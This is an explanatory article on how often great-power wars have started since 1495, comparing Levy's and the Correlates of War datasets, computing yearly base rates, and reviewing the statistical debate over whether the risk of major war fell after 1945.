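# How often great-power war has followed periods of rapid technological change and economic interdependence

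## What is being counted, and why the question arises

A great-power war is one in which the strongest states of the day fight on opposing sides. One began in Europe in the summer of 1914. By 1913, a long run of good years had made the continent richer than it had ever been. Factories were switching from steam to electricity, and cars, aircraft and radio had all arrived within a generation. Trade and investment were heavy between the states that were about to fight, and Britain was Germany's largest export market. All eight great powers eventually joined the war, and they lost about 7.7 million soldiers in battle, according to the figures in Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3*, a study of wars and economic cycles.

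The sequence raises the general question of whether great-power war tends to follow periods of rapid technological change and growing trade. The question comes up again when leading states trade heavily and compete over a new technology, as the United States and China now do over artificial intelligence. The case of 1914 is not enough to answer it. Let W stand for the start of a great-power war in a given year, and B for a recent boom in technology and trade. Answering the question requires comparing P(W | B), the probability of W given B, with P(W | not B), the probability in all other years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 wars started in 200 years with a recent boom and 9 in 300 other years. Both rates are 3 per cent a year, so knowing that a boom had taken place would not help a forecaster. If only 3 wars had started in the other years, the rate after booms would be three times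 the rate in other years.

The comparison must therefore include booms that ended without a great-power war and wars that followed economic downturns. World trade grew quickly in the decades around 2000, and no great powers fought each other. The Second World War began in 1939, after a decade in which trade had shrunk. Even a clear difference between the rate of war after booms and the rate after other periods would not establish the cause, since something else, such as the rise of a new industrial power, might produce both.

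### Who is on the list of great powers

A great power is one of the few states with the greatest military and economic strength and with interests across the whole system of states. Sweden, for example, was one for about a century, until 1721. The political scientist Jack Levy compiled the most widely used list for the centuries before 1815. In *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (1994), he counts a state as a great power only if it has high military capability relative to other states, can project it abroad, plays a large role in international politics, and is recognized as a great power by the others.

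Tests of whether a state is a great power are hard to apply strictly. Danilovic's *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers* groups them under power, geographic reach and status, and finds problems with all of them ("major power" means the same as "great power"). A strict test of reach would exclude Austria-Hungary and Japan, which rarely pursued interests beyond their own regions. Scholars mostly infer status from behaviour, so they can be sure a state was a great power only after it has acted like one.

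The table shows the list from Levy's *Theories of General War* alongside Small and Singer's list for the period since 1815, from *Patterns in International Warfare, 1816-1965*. An open end date means the state was still on the list when its compilers finished.

| State | Levy (from 1495) | Small and Singer (from 1815) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1495– | 1815–1940, 1945– |
| England, later Britain | 1495– | 1815– |
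| Austrian Habsburgs, later Austria-Hungary | 1495–1519, 1556–1918 | 1815–1918 |
| Spain | 1495–1519, 1556–1808 | not listed |
| United Habsburgs (Spain and Austria under one crown) | 1519–1556 | before the period |
| Ottoman Empire | 1495–1699 | not listed |
| Netherlands | 1609–1713 | not listed |
| Sweden | 1617–1721 | not listed |
| Russia, Soviet Union | 1721– | 1815–1917, 1921– |
| Prussia, later Germany | 1740– | 1815–1918, 1925–1945 |
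| Italy | 1861–1943 | 1860–1943 |
| United States | 1898– | 1899– |
| Japan | 1905–1945 | 1895–1945 |
| China | 1949– | 1950– |

Many of these dates coincide with wars. The United States enters Levy's list in the year it fought Spain, Japan in the year it defeated Russia, and Prussia in the year it invaded Silesia. The Netherlands and Sweden leave the list at the end of long wars. If states earn great-power status by fighting, part of the association between great powers and war comes from how scholars draw up the list. Small and Singer wondered whether war might be a prerequisite for that status.

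Most disagreements between the lists are over a year or two, but a few change the count of wars. Levy does not count the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 as a great-power war, because Japan joins his list only in 1905. It is one by Small and Singer's dates, and it falls in the middle of the boom before 1914. Levy, who keeps Russia on his list throughout, counts foreign intervention in the Russian Civil War of 1918–21 as a great-power war, but Small and Singer drop Russia for most of those years.

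The Korean War of 1950–53 counts as a great-power war because Levy classes China as a great power from 1949. Kenneth Waltz, whose list Danilovic reprints, recognised only the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers after 1945. The war would not count under his list, because Levy's data do not include the Soviet Union among the belligerents. The long peace, the period without a war between great powers, would begin in 1945 instead of 1953.

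### Wars, onsets and rates

Most scholars require at least 1,000 battle deaths before they call a conflict a war. A great-power war must also have great powers on opposing sides, as the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 did. Levy lists the 1956 war in which Britain and France fought Egypt, but does not count it as a war between great powers because the two were on the same side. The death threshold excludes other cases, such as the 1969 border fighting between Soviet and Chinese troops, which Levy does not list. Both states had nuclear weapons at the time.

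A general war is a great-power war that draws in most of the great powers. All six great powers of the time fought in the Napoleonic Wars, for example. Levy collects several rival definitions in *Theories of General War*. Geoffrey Blainey required eight states, at least four of them major. Michael Mandelbaum required all the major states. Quincy Wright accepted any war of two years or more with a great power on each side, which includes the War of the American Revolution. Levy's own definition requires a minimum share of the great powers to take part, more than 1,000 battle deaths per million Europeans, and a real possibility that victory for one side would overthrow the leading power. Ten wars meet it, and tripling the death threshold would remove only one, the Dutch war of independence and the Spanish Armada, which Levy counts as a single war.

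How to count the two world wars is a bigger problem for this question. Several theorists, including Immanuel Wallerstein, George Modelski and Robert Gilpin, treat 1914 to 1945 as a single war. Levy objects that they follow no general rule for merging wars. Only nine years separated the Dutch war from the Thirty Years' War, compared with two decades between the world wars, yet nobody merges the earlier pair. Merging the world wars would leave only one general war in the industrial age to compare with the record of industrial booms.

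An onset is the start of a war, counted once. The First World War is one onset, in 1914, although it was under way in five calendar years. Counting onsets instead of wars under way can change a result. Small and Singer found no cycle in the amount of war beginning each year, but found a rhythm of about twenty years in the amount under way. Sarkees (2023), in *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*, dates an onset by the first day of sustained combat. If the parties doing most of the fighting change, Sarkees records the end of the first war and the start of a new one of a different type.

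How to count a long conflict is partly a matter of judgement. Levy splits the Thirty Years' War into four wars, so a scholar who treats it as one war counts three fewer onsets.

A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a defined set of past cases or years. Five onsets in 100 years make a base rate of 5 per cent a year. The hazard is the chance that a war starts in a given year if none is already under way, so it counts only years at risk. If war was already under way in 20 of those 100 years, the same five onsets fall in 80 years at risk and the hazard is 6.25 per cent. The two rates differ greatly in some centuries because few years were free of war. Leaving aside wars against the Ottomans, Goldstein finds only three years between 1511 and 1606 without a great-power war.

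The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. For a forecast about today, it could be every year since 1495 or only the nuclear era, since 1945. Either choice can be defended, and much of the later argument is about which to make.

### The two main datasets

Levy's dataset covers 1495 to 1975 and contains 119 wars, each involving at least one great power. In 64 of them, great powers fought on both sides. A war must average at least 1,000 battle deaths a year to be included, which excludes long conflicts with little fighting.

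*War in the Modern Great Power System* (Levy 1983) gives several reasons for including wars before 1816. The standard data, which began that year, contained fewer than ten wars between great powers, too few for statistical work. Starting in the nineteenth century, the most peaceful of the modern centuries, also makes later trends look worse than they are. And studying how technology affects the frequency of war requires a comparison with pre-industrial centuries, when technology was less advanced and changed more slowly.

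Levy's data cover a long period, but his great powers before 1898 are all European or Ottoman, so the data omit Japan's war against Ming China in Korea in the 1590s.

The other dataset comes from the Correlates of War Project, started by David Singer and Melvin Small. It covers all states, large and small, from 1 January 1816. Under the project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), a state qualifies before 1920 if it had more than 500,000 people and received diplomatic missions from Britain and France. After 1920, it qualifies if it either belonged to the League of Nations or the United Nations, or had more than 500,000 people and received missions from any two major powers.

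Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* gives the project's definition of war as sustained combat between organised armed forces, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. Only military deaths count, and the project excludes massacres because the victims could not fight back. A state becomes a participant by committing 1,000 troops or losing 100. The project also lists civil and colonial wars, but only its interstate wars matter here.

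Levy built the longer list using the project's rules, and the two lists are nearly the same after 1815. Because they are not independent, their agreement on the nineteenth and twentieth centuries adds little evidence.

The Correlates of War Project also publishes a file of wars by dyad, or pair of states, described in its *COW War Data, 1816–2007*. In that file, a war starts separately for each pair, with the first battle between their forces. The First World War is therefore one onset in Levy's list but many in the dyadic file, all rooted in the same crisis. A statistician who treated those onsets as independent would greatly overstate how much evidence 1914 provides. A further file covers milder conflicts, called militarised disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of force that may fall short of war. It runs to 2014, according to the project's *data sets* page, whereas the interstate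 war list stops at 2007.

Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *A deeper look at interstate war data*, report many errors in the project's war list. Their corrected list runs to 2013 and includes wars with as few as 500 battle deaths.

### Measuring trade ties and technological change

Economic interdependence means ties of trade, investment and finance that would be costly for states to break. The most common measure is trade openness, a country's exports plus imports divided by its output. A country with an output of 100, exports of 15 and imports of 15 has an openness of 30 per cent. Trade openness describes a period well, but it does not show how closely a state is tied to a particular rival.

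Scholars measure economic interdependence between two states by the trade between them. Some divide that trade by a state's output and others by its total trade, and the results can differ widely. Suppose a state has an output of 1,000 and total trade of 50, of which 40 is with its rival. Trade with the rival is 80 per cent of its total trade, which suggests heavy dependence, but only 4 per cent of its output. If the rival is smaller, with an output of 200, the same trade is 20 per cent of the rival's output. Many researchers use the lower of the two states' figures because they reason that the less dependent state is freer to start a war. None of these ratios measures how hard the goods would be to replace, so a dollar of oil counts the same as a dollar of toys.

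Economic interdependence includes capital flows as well as trade. The usual measures are annual cross-border investment or the stock of foreign assets, each divided by output. The historical figures are patchier than those for trade.

Technological change is harder to measure. Patent counts go back a long way, but patent laws differ between countries and most patents are worth little. Adoption data record when a country first used a technology, or how widely it spread. For weapons, Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* records when each state's military or police adopted 29 technologies. A third approach tracks the growth of leading industries, such as cotton textiles around 1800 or steel, chemicals and electrical goods a century later. Researchers have to decide which industries were leading, usually in hindsight.

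Whether a war followed a technological boom can depend on how the boom is measured. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through many industries and raises productivity over decades. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the large productivity gains in American factories came in the 1920s. The First World War therefore came after the electrical boom if the boom is dated by invention, but before it if the boom is dated by productivity.

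Trade is easier to date, and economic historians usually identify two waves of globalisation. The first accelerated after about 1870, as steamships, railways and the telegraph cut the cost of transport and communication and the gold standard made it easier to invest abroad. It ended in 1914. Trade partly recovered in the 1920s, then collapsed after 1929 as governments raised tariffs and imposed quotas and currency controls. The second wave began after 1945 with negotiated tariff cuts. Container shipping and the opening of China later increased trade further, and by the end of the century trade openness was well above its 1913 level. It has roughly levelled off since the financial crisis of 2008. A yearly series on world trade since 1870 therefore has more than 150 entries but only two long rises and one decline.

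## How often great powers have fought since 1495

The longest record is Levy's list of 119 wars, which Goldstein reprints with dates and battle deaths. The table groups the wars by the period in which they began. The last column includes only soldiers the great powers lost in wars against each other.

| Period | Wars involving a great power | Wars between great powers | General wars | Mean battle deaths per war between great powers |
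|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 38 | 27 | 1 | 33,000 |
| 1600–1699 | 29 | 17 | 3 | 225,000 |
| 1700–1799 | 17 | 10 | 4 | 349,000 |
| 1800–1899 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 464,000 |
| 1900–1975 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 4,332,000 |
| Total | 119 | 64 | 10 | |

The ten general wars come from Levy's comparison of rival definitions, which appears in Goldstein's *War/Hegemony Debate 2*. No general war begins in the nineteenth century because Levy treats the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars as one war that began in 1792. In his longer list, he counts them separately and dates the start of the Napoleonic Wars to 1803.

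Wars between great powers became much rarer, and the decline was steady. Twenty-seven began in the first 105 years of the record and only ten in the last 176. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, puts the average over five centuries at about one a decade.

Part of the decline comes from how Levy compiled the list. The Habsburg emperor Charles V fought France five times between 1521 and 1556, and Levy counts each as a separate war. Levy's treatment of the Ottoman Empire has a larger effect. The empire fought in 15 of the 64 wars, and 11 of those 15 began before 1600. Levy stops counting it as a great power in 1699, so later Russian and Austrian wars against it are not on the list. Without the Ottoman wars, the five periods have 16, 13, 10, 5 and 5 wars between great powers. The number still falls by about two-thirds, compared with four-fifths on the full list.

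The wars that did occur became far deadlier. The two world wars largely determine the table's mean for the last period, but the median also rose, from 24,000 deaths in the first period to 955,000 in the last. Population growth explains some of the increase. The Second World War killed about ten times as many great-power soldiers as the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–13), but about seven and a half times as many relative to Europe's population.

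Goldstein finds the same pattern in yearly deaths. Until the early seventeenth century, wars between great powers killed about 10,000 soldiers a year. The worst wars of the next two centuries killed about 100,000 a year, and the world wars about two million. Years without a great-power war, once rare, became normal over the same centuries.

### From a count to a yearly chance

A common estimate of the risk of systemic war, which means roughly the same as general war, is 2 per cent a year. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller arrived at this figure after finding an average of two systemic wars per century over the past five centuries. In an interview for Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, he gave the average as one or two "big wars" per century and referred to the two world wars.

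Levy lists ten general wars. Over the 532 years from 1495 to 2026, that is a rate of 1.9 per cent a year, which supports the estimate of 2 per cent for general wars. But 2 per cent is far too low as a historical average for all great-power wars, of which Levy counts more than six times as many.

Suppose that the hazard is the same every year, and call it h. The chance of getting through one year without a war is then 1 − h. For two years it is (1 − h)², and for T years it is (1 − h)^T. With h = 0.02, the chance of no war is:

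- 0.98^81, or about 19 per cent, for the 81 years from 1946 to 2026
- 0.98^73, or about 23 per cent, for the 73 years from 1954 to 2026

If the risk of a general war had stayed at 2 per cent a year, a peace as long as the present one would still occur about one time in five. The absence of a general war since 1945 is therefore not enough on its own to show whether the risk fell. At the same rate, 150 years of peace would have a probability of just under 5 per cent, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Braumoeller gives 150 years as the time needed to establish a trend towards peace.

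The 23 per cent figure mixes two definitions of war. It covers the period since the Korean War but uses the rate for general wars, and Korea is not one of Levy's ten general wars. If Korea counts, the rate should include wars of its kind.

Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, quote a calculation that Levy published in 1991. Based on the previous five centuries, Levy put the chance of no war between the great powers from 1945 to 1989 at about one in 200. This implies about an 11 per cent chance of war each year. If the chance were 2 per cent a year, the probability of the same 44 years of peace would be 41 per cent.

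### How the rate moves with the definition

The next table applies the same arithmetic to six counts. The rate h is the number of onsets divided by the number of calendar years up to 2026, and the chance of at least one war in T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Levy's list ends in 1975, but no later war meets his definition of a great-power war. The brackets show 95 per cent intervals, which give the plausible range for the true rate if onsets were independent.

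| Wars counted | Onsets | Annual chance | 10-year chance | 25-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All great-power wars since 1495 (Levy) | 64 in 532 years | 12.0% (9.3–15.4) | 72% (62–81) | 96% (91–98) |
| General wars since 1495 (Levy) | 10 in 532 years | 1.9% (0.9–3.5) | 17% (9–30) | 38% (20–59) |
| All great-power wars since 1816 (Levy) | 9 in 211 years | 4.3% (2.0–8.1) | 35% (18–57) | 66% (39–88) |
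| The same, without Korea | 8 in 211 years | 3.8% (1.6–7.5) | 32% (15–54) | 62% (34–86) |
| All great-power wars since 1816 (Siverson and Ward) | 10 in 211 years | 4.7% (2.3–8.7) | 38% (21–60) | 70% (44–90) |
| General wars since 1816 (Levy) | 2 in 211 years | 0.9% (0.1–3.4) | 9% (1–29) | 21% (3–58) |

The first row slightly overstates the annual chance, because two great-power wars began in the same year six times. At least one great-power war began in 58 of the 532 years, or 10.9 per cent.

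The annual chance of a great-power war starting ranges from about 1 per cent to 12 per cent, and the 25-year chance from about one in five to near certainty, depending mostly on whether the count includes all great-power wars or only general wars. Starting the count in 1816 cuts the rate for all great-power wars by almost two-thirds, because so many of them took place in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. It also halves the rate for general wars, but only two have begun since then, so the uncertainty interval is wide enough that the difference could easily be chance.

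Scholars disagree about individual wars even in the well-documented period since 1816. Siverson and Ward use the Correlates of War list of major powers and find ten wars. They include the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and a Soviet–Japanese border battle of 1938, neither of which Levy counts as a great-power war, and they leave out the Russian Civil War. Goldstein also reprints a list by Raimo Väyrynen, who finds nine wars since 1825. Levy finds nine too, but he includes the war of 1859 between France and Austria instead of the Russo-Japanese War. Only seven wars are on all three lists, and eleven are on at least one. Over 211 years, the rate is 3.3 per cent a year for the seven and 5.2 per cent for the eleven, so these disagreements affect the rate much less than the choice between counting only general wars and counting all great-power wars.

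Lists of general wars differ proportionally more than lists of all great-power wars. Levy counts ten general wars, Modelski five global wars since 1494, and Wallerstein three world wars. Modelski and Wallerstein both treat 1914–45 as a single war. On these counts, such a war began in about 1.9, 0.9 and 0.6 per cent of years, respectively.

Another approach is to count wars by their effect on history. In The MIT Press Reader's *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History*, Vaclav Smil lists the Napoleonic Wars, the Taiping rebellion in China, the American Civil War and the two world wars as the five "transformational" wars of two centuries. Two of the five were civil wars, so the list does not measure great-power war. Smil finds that such wars recur about every 35 years and puts the chance of another within 50 years at roughly 20 per cent. These figures are inconsistent if the risk is constant,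 because one war starting every 35 years implies a chance of about 76 per cent over 50 years.

### Korea, the 1969 clashes and Ukraine

Three conflicts since 1945 raise questions about what counts as a great-power war. The Korean War easily passes the death threshold, with 955,000 battle deaths among the great powers in Levy's data. Both main datasets include it as a great-power war because they list China as a great power by then.

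Levy's list has five great-power wars in the twentieth century, but he later gave the number as three, noting that it would be five with Korea and the short Soviet–Japanese war of 1939. Leaving out Korea lowers the rate since 1495 only from 12.0 to 11.8 per cent, and the rate since 1816 from 4.3 to 3.8 per cent, but it has a larger effect on the length of the long peace.

The Soviet–Chinese border fighting of 1969 falls below the death threshold for a war, so it counts as a militarised dispute. Smil thinks the two states came very close to a massive conflict.

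Adding the 1969 clashes to Levy's count since 1816 would raise it from nine to ten, a rate of 4.7 per cent a year. The long peace would then date from 1969, and if the chance of war were 2 per cent a year, a peace that long would have about a 32 per cent chance of occurring. But lowering the threshold to include 1969 would require lowering it for every earlier century too. Small clashes between great powers were probably common in the sixteenth century, and few left reliable records of the dead, so the rate for the whole period would rise by an unknown amount.

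Both main lists end before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Under their rules, the war would count as one involving a great power but not as one between great powers, because Russia counts as a great power and Ukraine does not. The United States, Britain and France supplied Ukraine with weapons and intelligence, but this does not make them participants under the Correlates of War rules, which look at troops committed or lost.

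Levy lists the United States as the only great power in the Vietnam War, even though the Soviet Union and China both armed North Vietnam. A researcher who counted the war in Ukraine as a great-power war because of Western aid would also have to count Vietnam, and probably the Soviet war in Afghanistan in the 1980s, because the United States armed the resistance there.

### Whether one war changes the chance of the next

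The formula (1 − h)^T assumes that the hazard is the same every year, whatever happened in the years before. That could be wrong, because a terrible war might make governments and voters reluctant to fight again, which would lower the hazard for a generation, or one war might set off others, which would raise it.

The first idea, the war-weariness hypothesis, is that states that have just fought a great-power war are less likely to fight another in the following years. Levy and Morgan (1986), in *The War-Weariness Hypothesis*, tested this on wars between great powers from 1500 to 1975, using several measures, and found no support for it. The world wars, two decades apart, are a familiar example of how little a terrible war may do to prevent another.

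The evidence is better for the second idea, but only while a war lasts. *War in the Modern Great Power System* reports that a new war is most likely when another is already under way, and that this effect disappears once the first war ends. The twentieth century fits the pattern, since four of the five wars on Levy's list that began in that century fall into two clusters. Foreign powers intervened in the Russian Civil War in 1918, before the First World War was over. The Second World War began in September 1939, while Soviet and Japanese troops were still fighting in Mongolia.

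A forecast made in peacetime should count only the years that began without a great-power war in progress. Since 1816, 191 of the 211 years have met that condition, and seven of Levy's nine great-power wars began when no other was under way. That gives a rate of about 3.7 per cent a year, slightly below the 4.3 per cent in the table. A similar correction is not practical for the sixteenth century, which had hardly any such years.

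The gaps between wars can also be used to test whether wars start independently and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If they do, short gaps are common and long ones are rare in a predictable proportion. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) applied this test to 95 wars between states of any size from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the longest gap was 18 years. When Clauset simulated a constant-rate process many times, about 13 per cent of the simulated histories fitted the predicted pattern at least as badly as the real one, so the record is compatible with a constant rate.

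Clauset's result is weak evidence about great powers, which fought each other in only a handful of those 95 wars. In a similar test, Levy's full list does not fit a constant rate. A constant rate from 1495 to 1999 would have meant about 13 new great-power wars in each century, but the actual numbers are 27, 17, 10, 5 and 5. By a chi-squared test, the probability of a split this uneven under a constant rate is less than 1 in 10,000. The 12 per cent average for the whole period therefore describes no single century well and is a poor guide to the present.

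The timing of general wars is more consistent with a constant rate. They began 39 years apart on average, and the longest gap was 122 years, from 1792 to 1914. If such wars started at a constant rate with that average, at least one of nine gaps would be at least that long about a third of the time. With so few wars, however, this test could miss a large change in the rate.

The changing number of great powers is another reason to doubt that the risk of war was constant. Siverson and Ward point out that more great powers make more pairs that could fight. The number of pairs rose from 10 in 1816, when there were five powers, to 28 by 1898, when there were eight, and was down to 6 in 1947. If each pair had the same yearly chance of war, the risk for the whole system would have nearly tripled over the nineteenth century without any pair becoming more hostile. But pairs do not go to war independently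 of one another. In 1914, war between some pairs drew in others.

Clustering also makes the intervals in the table too narrow, because they are calculated as if the nine great-power wars since 1816 were independent. If the wars that began in 1914 and 1918 count as one outbreak, and the two that began in 1939 as another, there are only seven. The annual rate is then 3.3 per cent, with an interval of 1.3 to 6.8 per cent.

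## Whether the risk fell after 1945

A rate calculated from the centuries before 1945 is a guide to the present only if wars still start and grow as they did then. Scholars disagree about whether war is stationary, meaning that its underlying rate does not change over time. Braumoeller and the computer scientist Aaron Clauset argue that the record gives no good reason to think very large wars have become less likely. If they are right, the long peace is luck, and such wars should return at roughly the old rate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the political scientist John Mueller and the historian Azar Gat argue that war has declined for lasting reasons. On their view, large wars should stay rare for many more decades.

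*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, surveys the case that war has declined. Mueller thinks people gradually came to see war as a stupid way to settle disputes. Gat traces the decline back many centuries and points to two long periods of peace between great powers in the nineteenth century. A review of Braumoeller's work published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo describes Pinker as claiming a jagged and reversible decline, mostly since 1945, which is a more modest claim than some critics suppose.

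Almost everyone in this debate thinks a huge war is still possible. The two sides disagree about how small the probability is, which is hard to estimate from a few decades of peace.

### A model in which nothing changed

Clauset's model has two parts, both proposed by the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson in the mid-twentieth century. The first is a constant rate of onset for interstate wars. The second is a power law for the number of battle deaths, x:

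Pr(x) ∝ x^(−α), for x ≥ 7,061

The exponent α determines how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. Clauset estimates it at 1.53, give or take 0.07, from the 51 wars above the threshold. The share of wars that reach size x therefore falls in proportion to x^(−0.53), so about 30 per cent of the wars that reach a given size also reach ten times that size. Of the wars that kill at least 10,000 soldiers, about 30 per cent kill at least 100,000 and about 9 per cent kill at least a million.

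Most familiar quantities, such as human height, do not follow a power law. Clauset calculates that if the heights of Americans did, with their present average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A long line of short people would then be weak evidence about the height of the tallest person still to come, just as decades of small wars are weak evidence about the chance of a huge one.

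To test whether 1945 was a turning point, Clauset simulated histories in which the chance that a war would be large never changed. Each simulation kept the real starting years of the 95 wars and drew a new size for every war at random from the 95 recorded sizes. Clauset classed the top quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. In the real record, 19 large wars began between 1823 and 1939, ten of them from 1914 onwards, and only five began between 1940 and 2003. But about 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a 64-year period with five or fewer large wars, so the model often produces a peace like the present one. About 11 per cent contained a period as violent as 1914–39.

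Clauset also ran the simulations forward from 2003 and compared them with a future in which large wars kept starting at the post-war pace of one every 12.8 years. The post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even with no large wars after 2003, that period would be only a few decades shorter. Clauset accepts, in Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten the period.

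The simulation takes the starting years as given, so it tests the sizes of wars more than their frequency. Clauset also suggests that Europe may have become more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total about the same. The risk of great-power war could therefore have fallen substantially without changing Clauset's result.

The assumption of a constant rate may also be wrong. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* finds that the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, which makes bursts of conflict and very long quiet periods both more common than a constant rate would. If so, a long peace is even weaker evidence of a lasting change.

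### How often states use force

To measure how ready states are to fight, Braumoeller counted how often they use force. Because there are far more states than in 1816, he divided the count by the number of politically relevant pairs of states, judged by geography and military power. Dividing by all possible pairs would overcorrect, since 50 states make 1,225 pairs and 190 make 17,955, and most of those pairs have neither the means nor a reason to fight. The number of uses of force held roughly steady until the First World War and then rose, but the rate per relevant pair shows essentially no trend, according to the Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?*.

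Braumoeller's later book, *Only the Dead*, describes larger changes. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half. The clearest drop therefore came around 1990, more than four decades after the long peace began. Uses of force seem to be a poor proxy for great-power war, because they were frequent in the decades when the great powers avoided fighting each other.

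Braumoeller attributes some of the variation to international orders, groups of states that accept common security rules under the leadership of one or more major powers. According to Law & Liberty's summary of the argument, an order makes conflict less likely among its members and more likely with outsiders. If so, peace between France and Germany since 1945 is weak evidence about the risk of war between the United States and China.

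Braumoeller finds no change in the tendency of wars to grow. Once a war has passed 1,000 battle deaths, it has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). Braumoeller estimates that if states fight 50 wars in the next century, there is about a 13 per cent chance that one of them will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle.

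### Deaths per person and the date of the break

Researchers who find a decline often use a different measure of war. In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) first use raw battle deaths and a break at 1945. They get almost the same exponent for both periods, 1.54 before and 1.55 after, which supports Clauset. They then divide deaths by world population, move the break to 1950, and add civil wars. With all three adjustments, they reject the hypothesis that nothing changed. This result depends heavily on dividing deaths by world population.

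World population grew from about one billion in 1800 to six billion in 2000, so the same number of battle deaths would be a sixth as large a share of the world's population in 2000 as in 1800. The 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War were about 0.8 per cent of the world's population at the time, but would be about 0.2 per cent today.

Spagat and van Weezel prefer the population-adjusted figure because it measures the risk that a randomly chosen person will die in a war. Clauset objects that dividing by population assumes every extra person adds equally to the violence, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Braumoeller similarly argues in National Geographic's *Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations Are Less Warlike* that almost anything states do will appear to decline when divided by a population that has grown so fast. Both measures are legitimate,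 but they measure different things, and Spagat and van Weezel say that their result does not refute Clauset's. Dividing deaths by population does not change the number of great-power wars that started.

Moving the break from 1945 to 1950 also makes the later period look more peaceful, because it puts the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War in the earlier period. Both began between 1946 and 1950 and were among the deadliest wars of the past two centuries.

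Studies disagree even without adjusting deaths for population. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) uses raw deaths from the same 95 wars as Clauset but finds signs of a break, most likely in 1950. It models the sizes of all the wars, whereas Clauset's power law covers only the largest. Nygård told the research magazine Apollon that wars after Korea killed a quarter as many people as those before it. Hjort added that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

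An earlier analysis by Hjort, published by the University of Oslo, puts the most likely break in February 1965, with an exponent of 1.45 before and 1.93 after. About 3 per cent of wars above Clauset's threshold would reach the size of the Second World War under the first exponent, and fewer than 0.1 per cent under the second. The difference has a p-value of 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times if the exponent had not changed. But Hjort had picked the date at which the gap was widest, so the p-value overstates the evidence. A more general test, done without assuming a particular kind of change, did not give strong enough evidence to reject a constant process.

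Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for breaks without fixing their number or dates in advance. In the raw Correlates of War data, which here included civil and colonial wars, they found two, one just before the First World War and one just after the Second. On this evidence, the unusual period may be the violent one from about 1910 to 1950, and the years since may be partly a return to normal.

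Other critics question the list of wars. The Correlates of War Project excludes many nineteenth-century wars because it tests whether Britain and France recognized the states involved. Spagat and colleagues use a newer dataset, Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. On that list, wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year up to 1950. At the same rate, about 82 would have begun from 1951 to 2011, but only 49 did. The probability of so few wars at an unchanged rate is less than 1 in 10,000. The evidence of a decline is weaker when the later period is compared with 1900–50 alone (a p-value of 0.07), and it also weakens when only the largest wars are counted. Many of the added wars were colonial, so the result supports a decline in wars of conquest more strongly than a decline in the likelihood of war between great powers.

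### Why a real decline would be hard to detect

A statistical test has low power if it would probably miss a real change, so finding no change with such a test is not evidence that there was none. Wars of above-median size began at a rate of about 0.6 a year, and Spagat and colleagues calculate that their test had less than an even chance of detecting a 30 per cent fall in that rate.

Great-power wars are about ten times rarer still. Levy's list has eight from 1816 to 1945, or 6.2 per cent a year, a rate that would have produced about five more in the 81 years since. If the true rate had halved in 1945, the expected number would be about 2.5. A researcher would then have only about a 29 per cent chance of detecting the change, because rejecting the old rate at the 5 per cent level requires seeing no more than one war.

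There has been one great-power war since 1945, if Korea counts. The next table gives the probability of so few wars after 1945 if the rate had stayed the same since 1816. For example, if nine wars were distributed at random across 211 years, there would be an 8 per cent chance of at most one in the last 81 years.

| Method of counting | With Korea | Without Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Each war separately | 8% | 2% |
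| The wars of 1914–18 as one outbreak, and those of 1939 as another | 18% | 5% |

The best single estimate from these figures is that the rate of great-power war fell by about four-fifths after 1945, from 6.2 to 1.2 per cent a year. Whether the fall is statistically significant depends on how the Korean War and the world wars are counted.

Spagat and van Weezel also warn against treating 5 per cent as a sharp cutoff. If another century of peace would be strong evidence of a change, another 50 years would already be fairly good evidence. They add that the data also do not rule out some more hopeful hypotheses, such as the idea that wars with more than five million battle deaths became extremely rare after 1945.

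### How large a new war could become

A forecast also needs some idea of how large a war might become. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied yearly battle deaths in civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008 in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. For each year of a war, they divided the next year's deaths by the current year's. A result of 2 means that deaths doubled, and 0.5 means that they halved.

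A war was about as likely to become more deadly from one year to the next as it was to become less deadly. It had about a 10 per cent chance each additional year of becoming roughly twice as deadly and about a 1 per cent chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly. For example, a war that killed 10,000 soldiers in its first year would have about a 1 per cent chance of killing at least 100,000 in its second.

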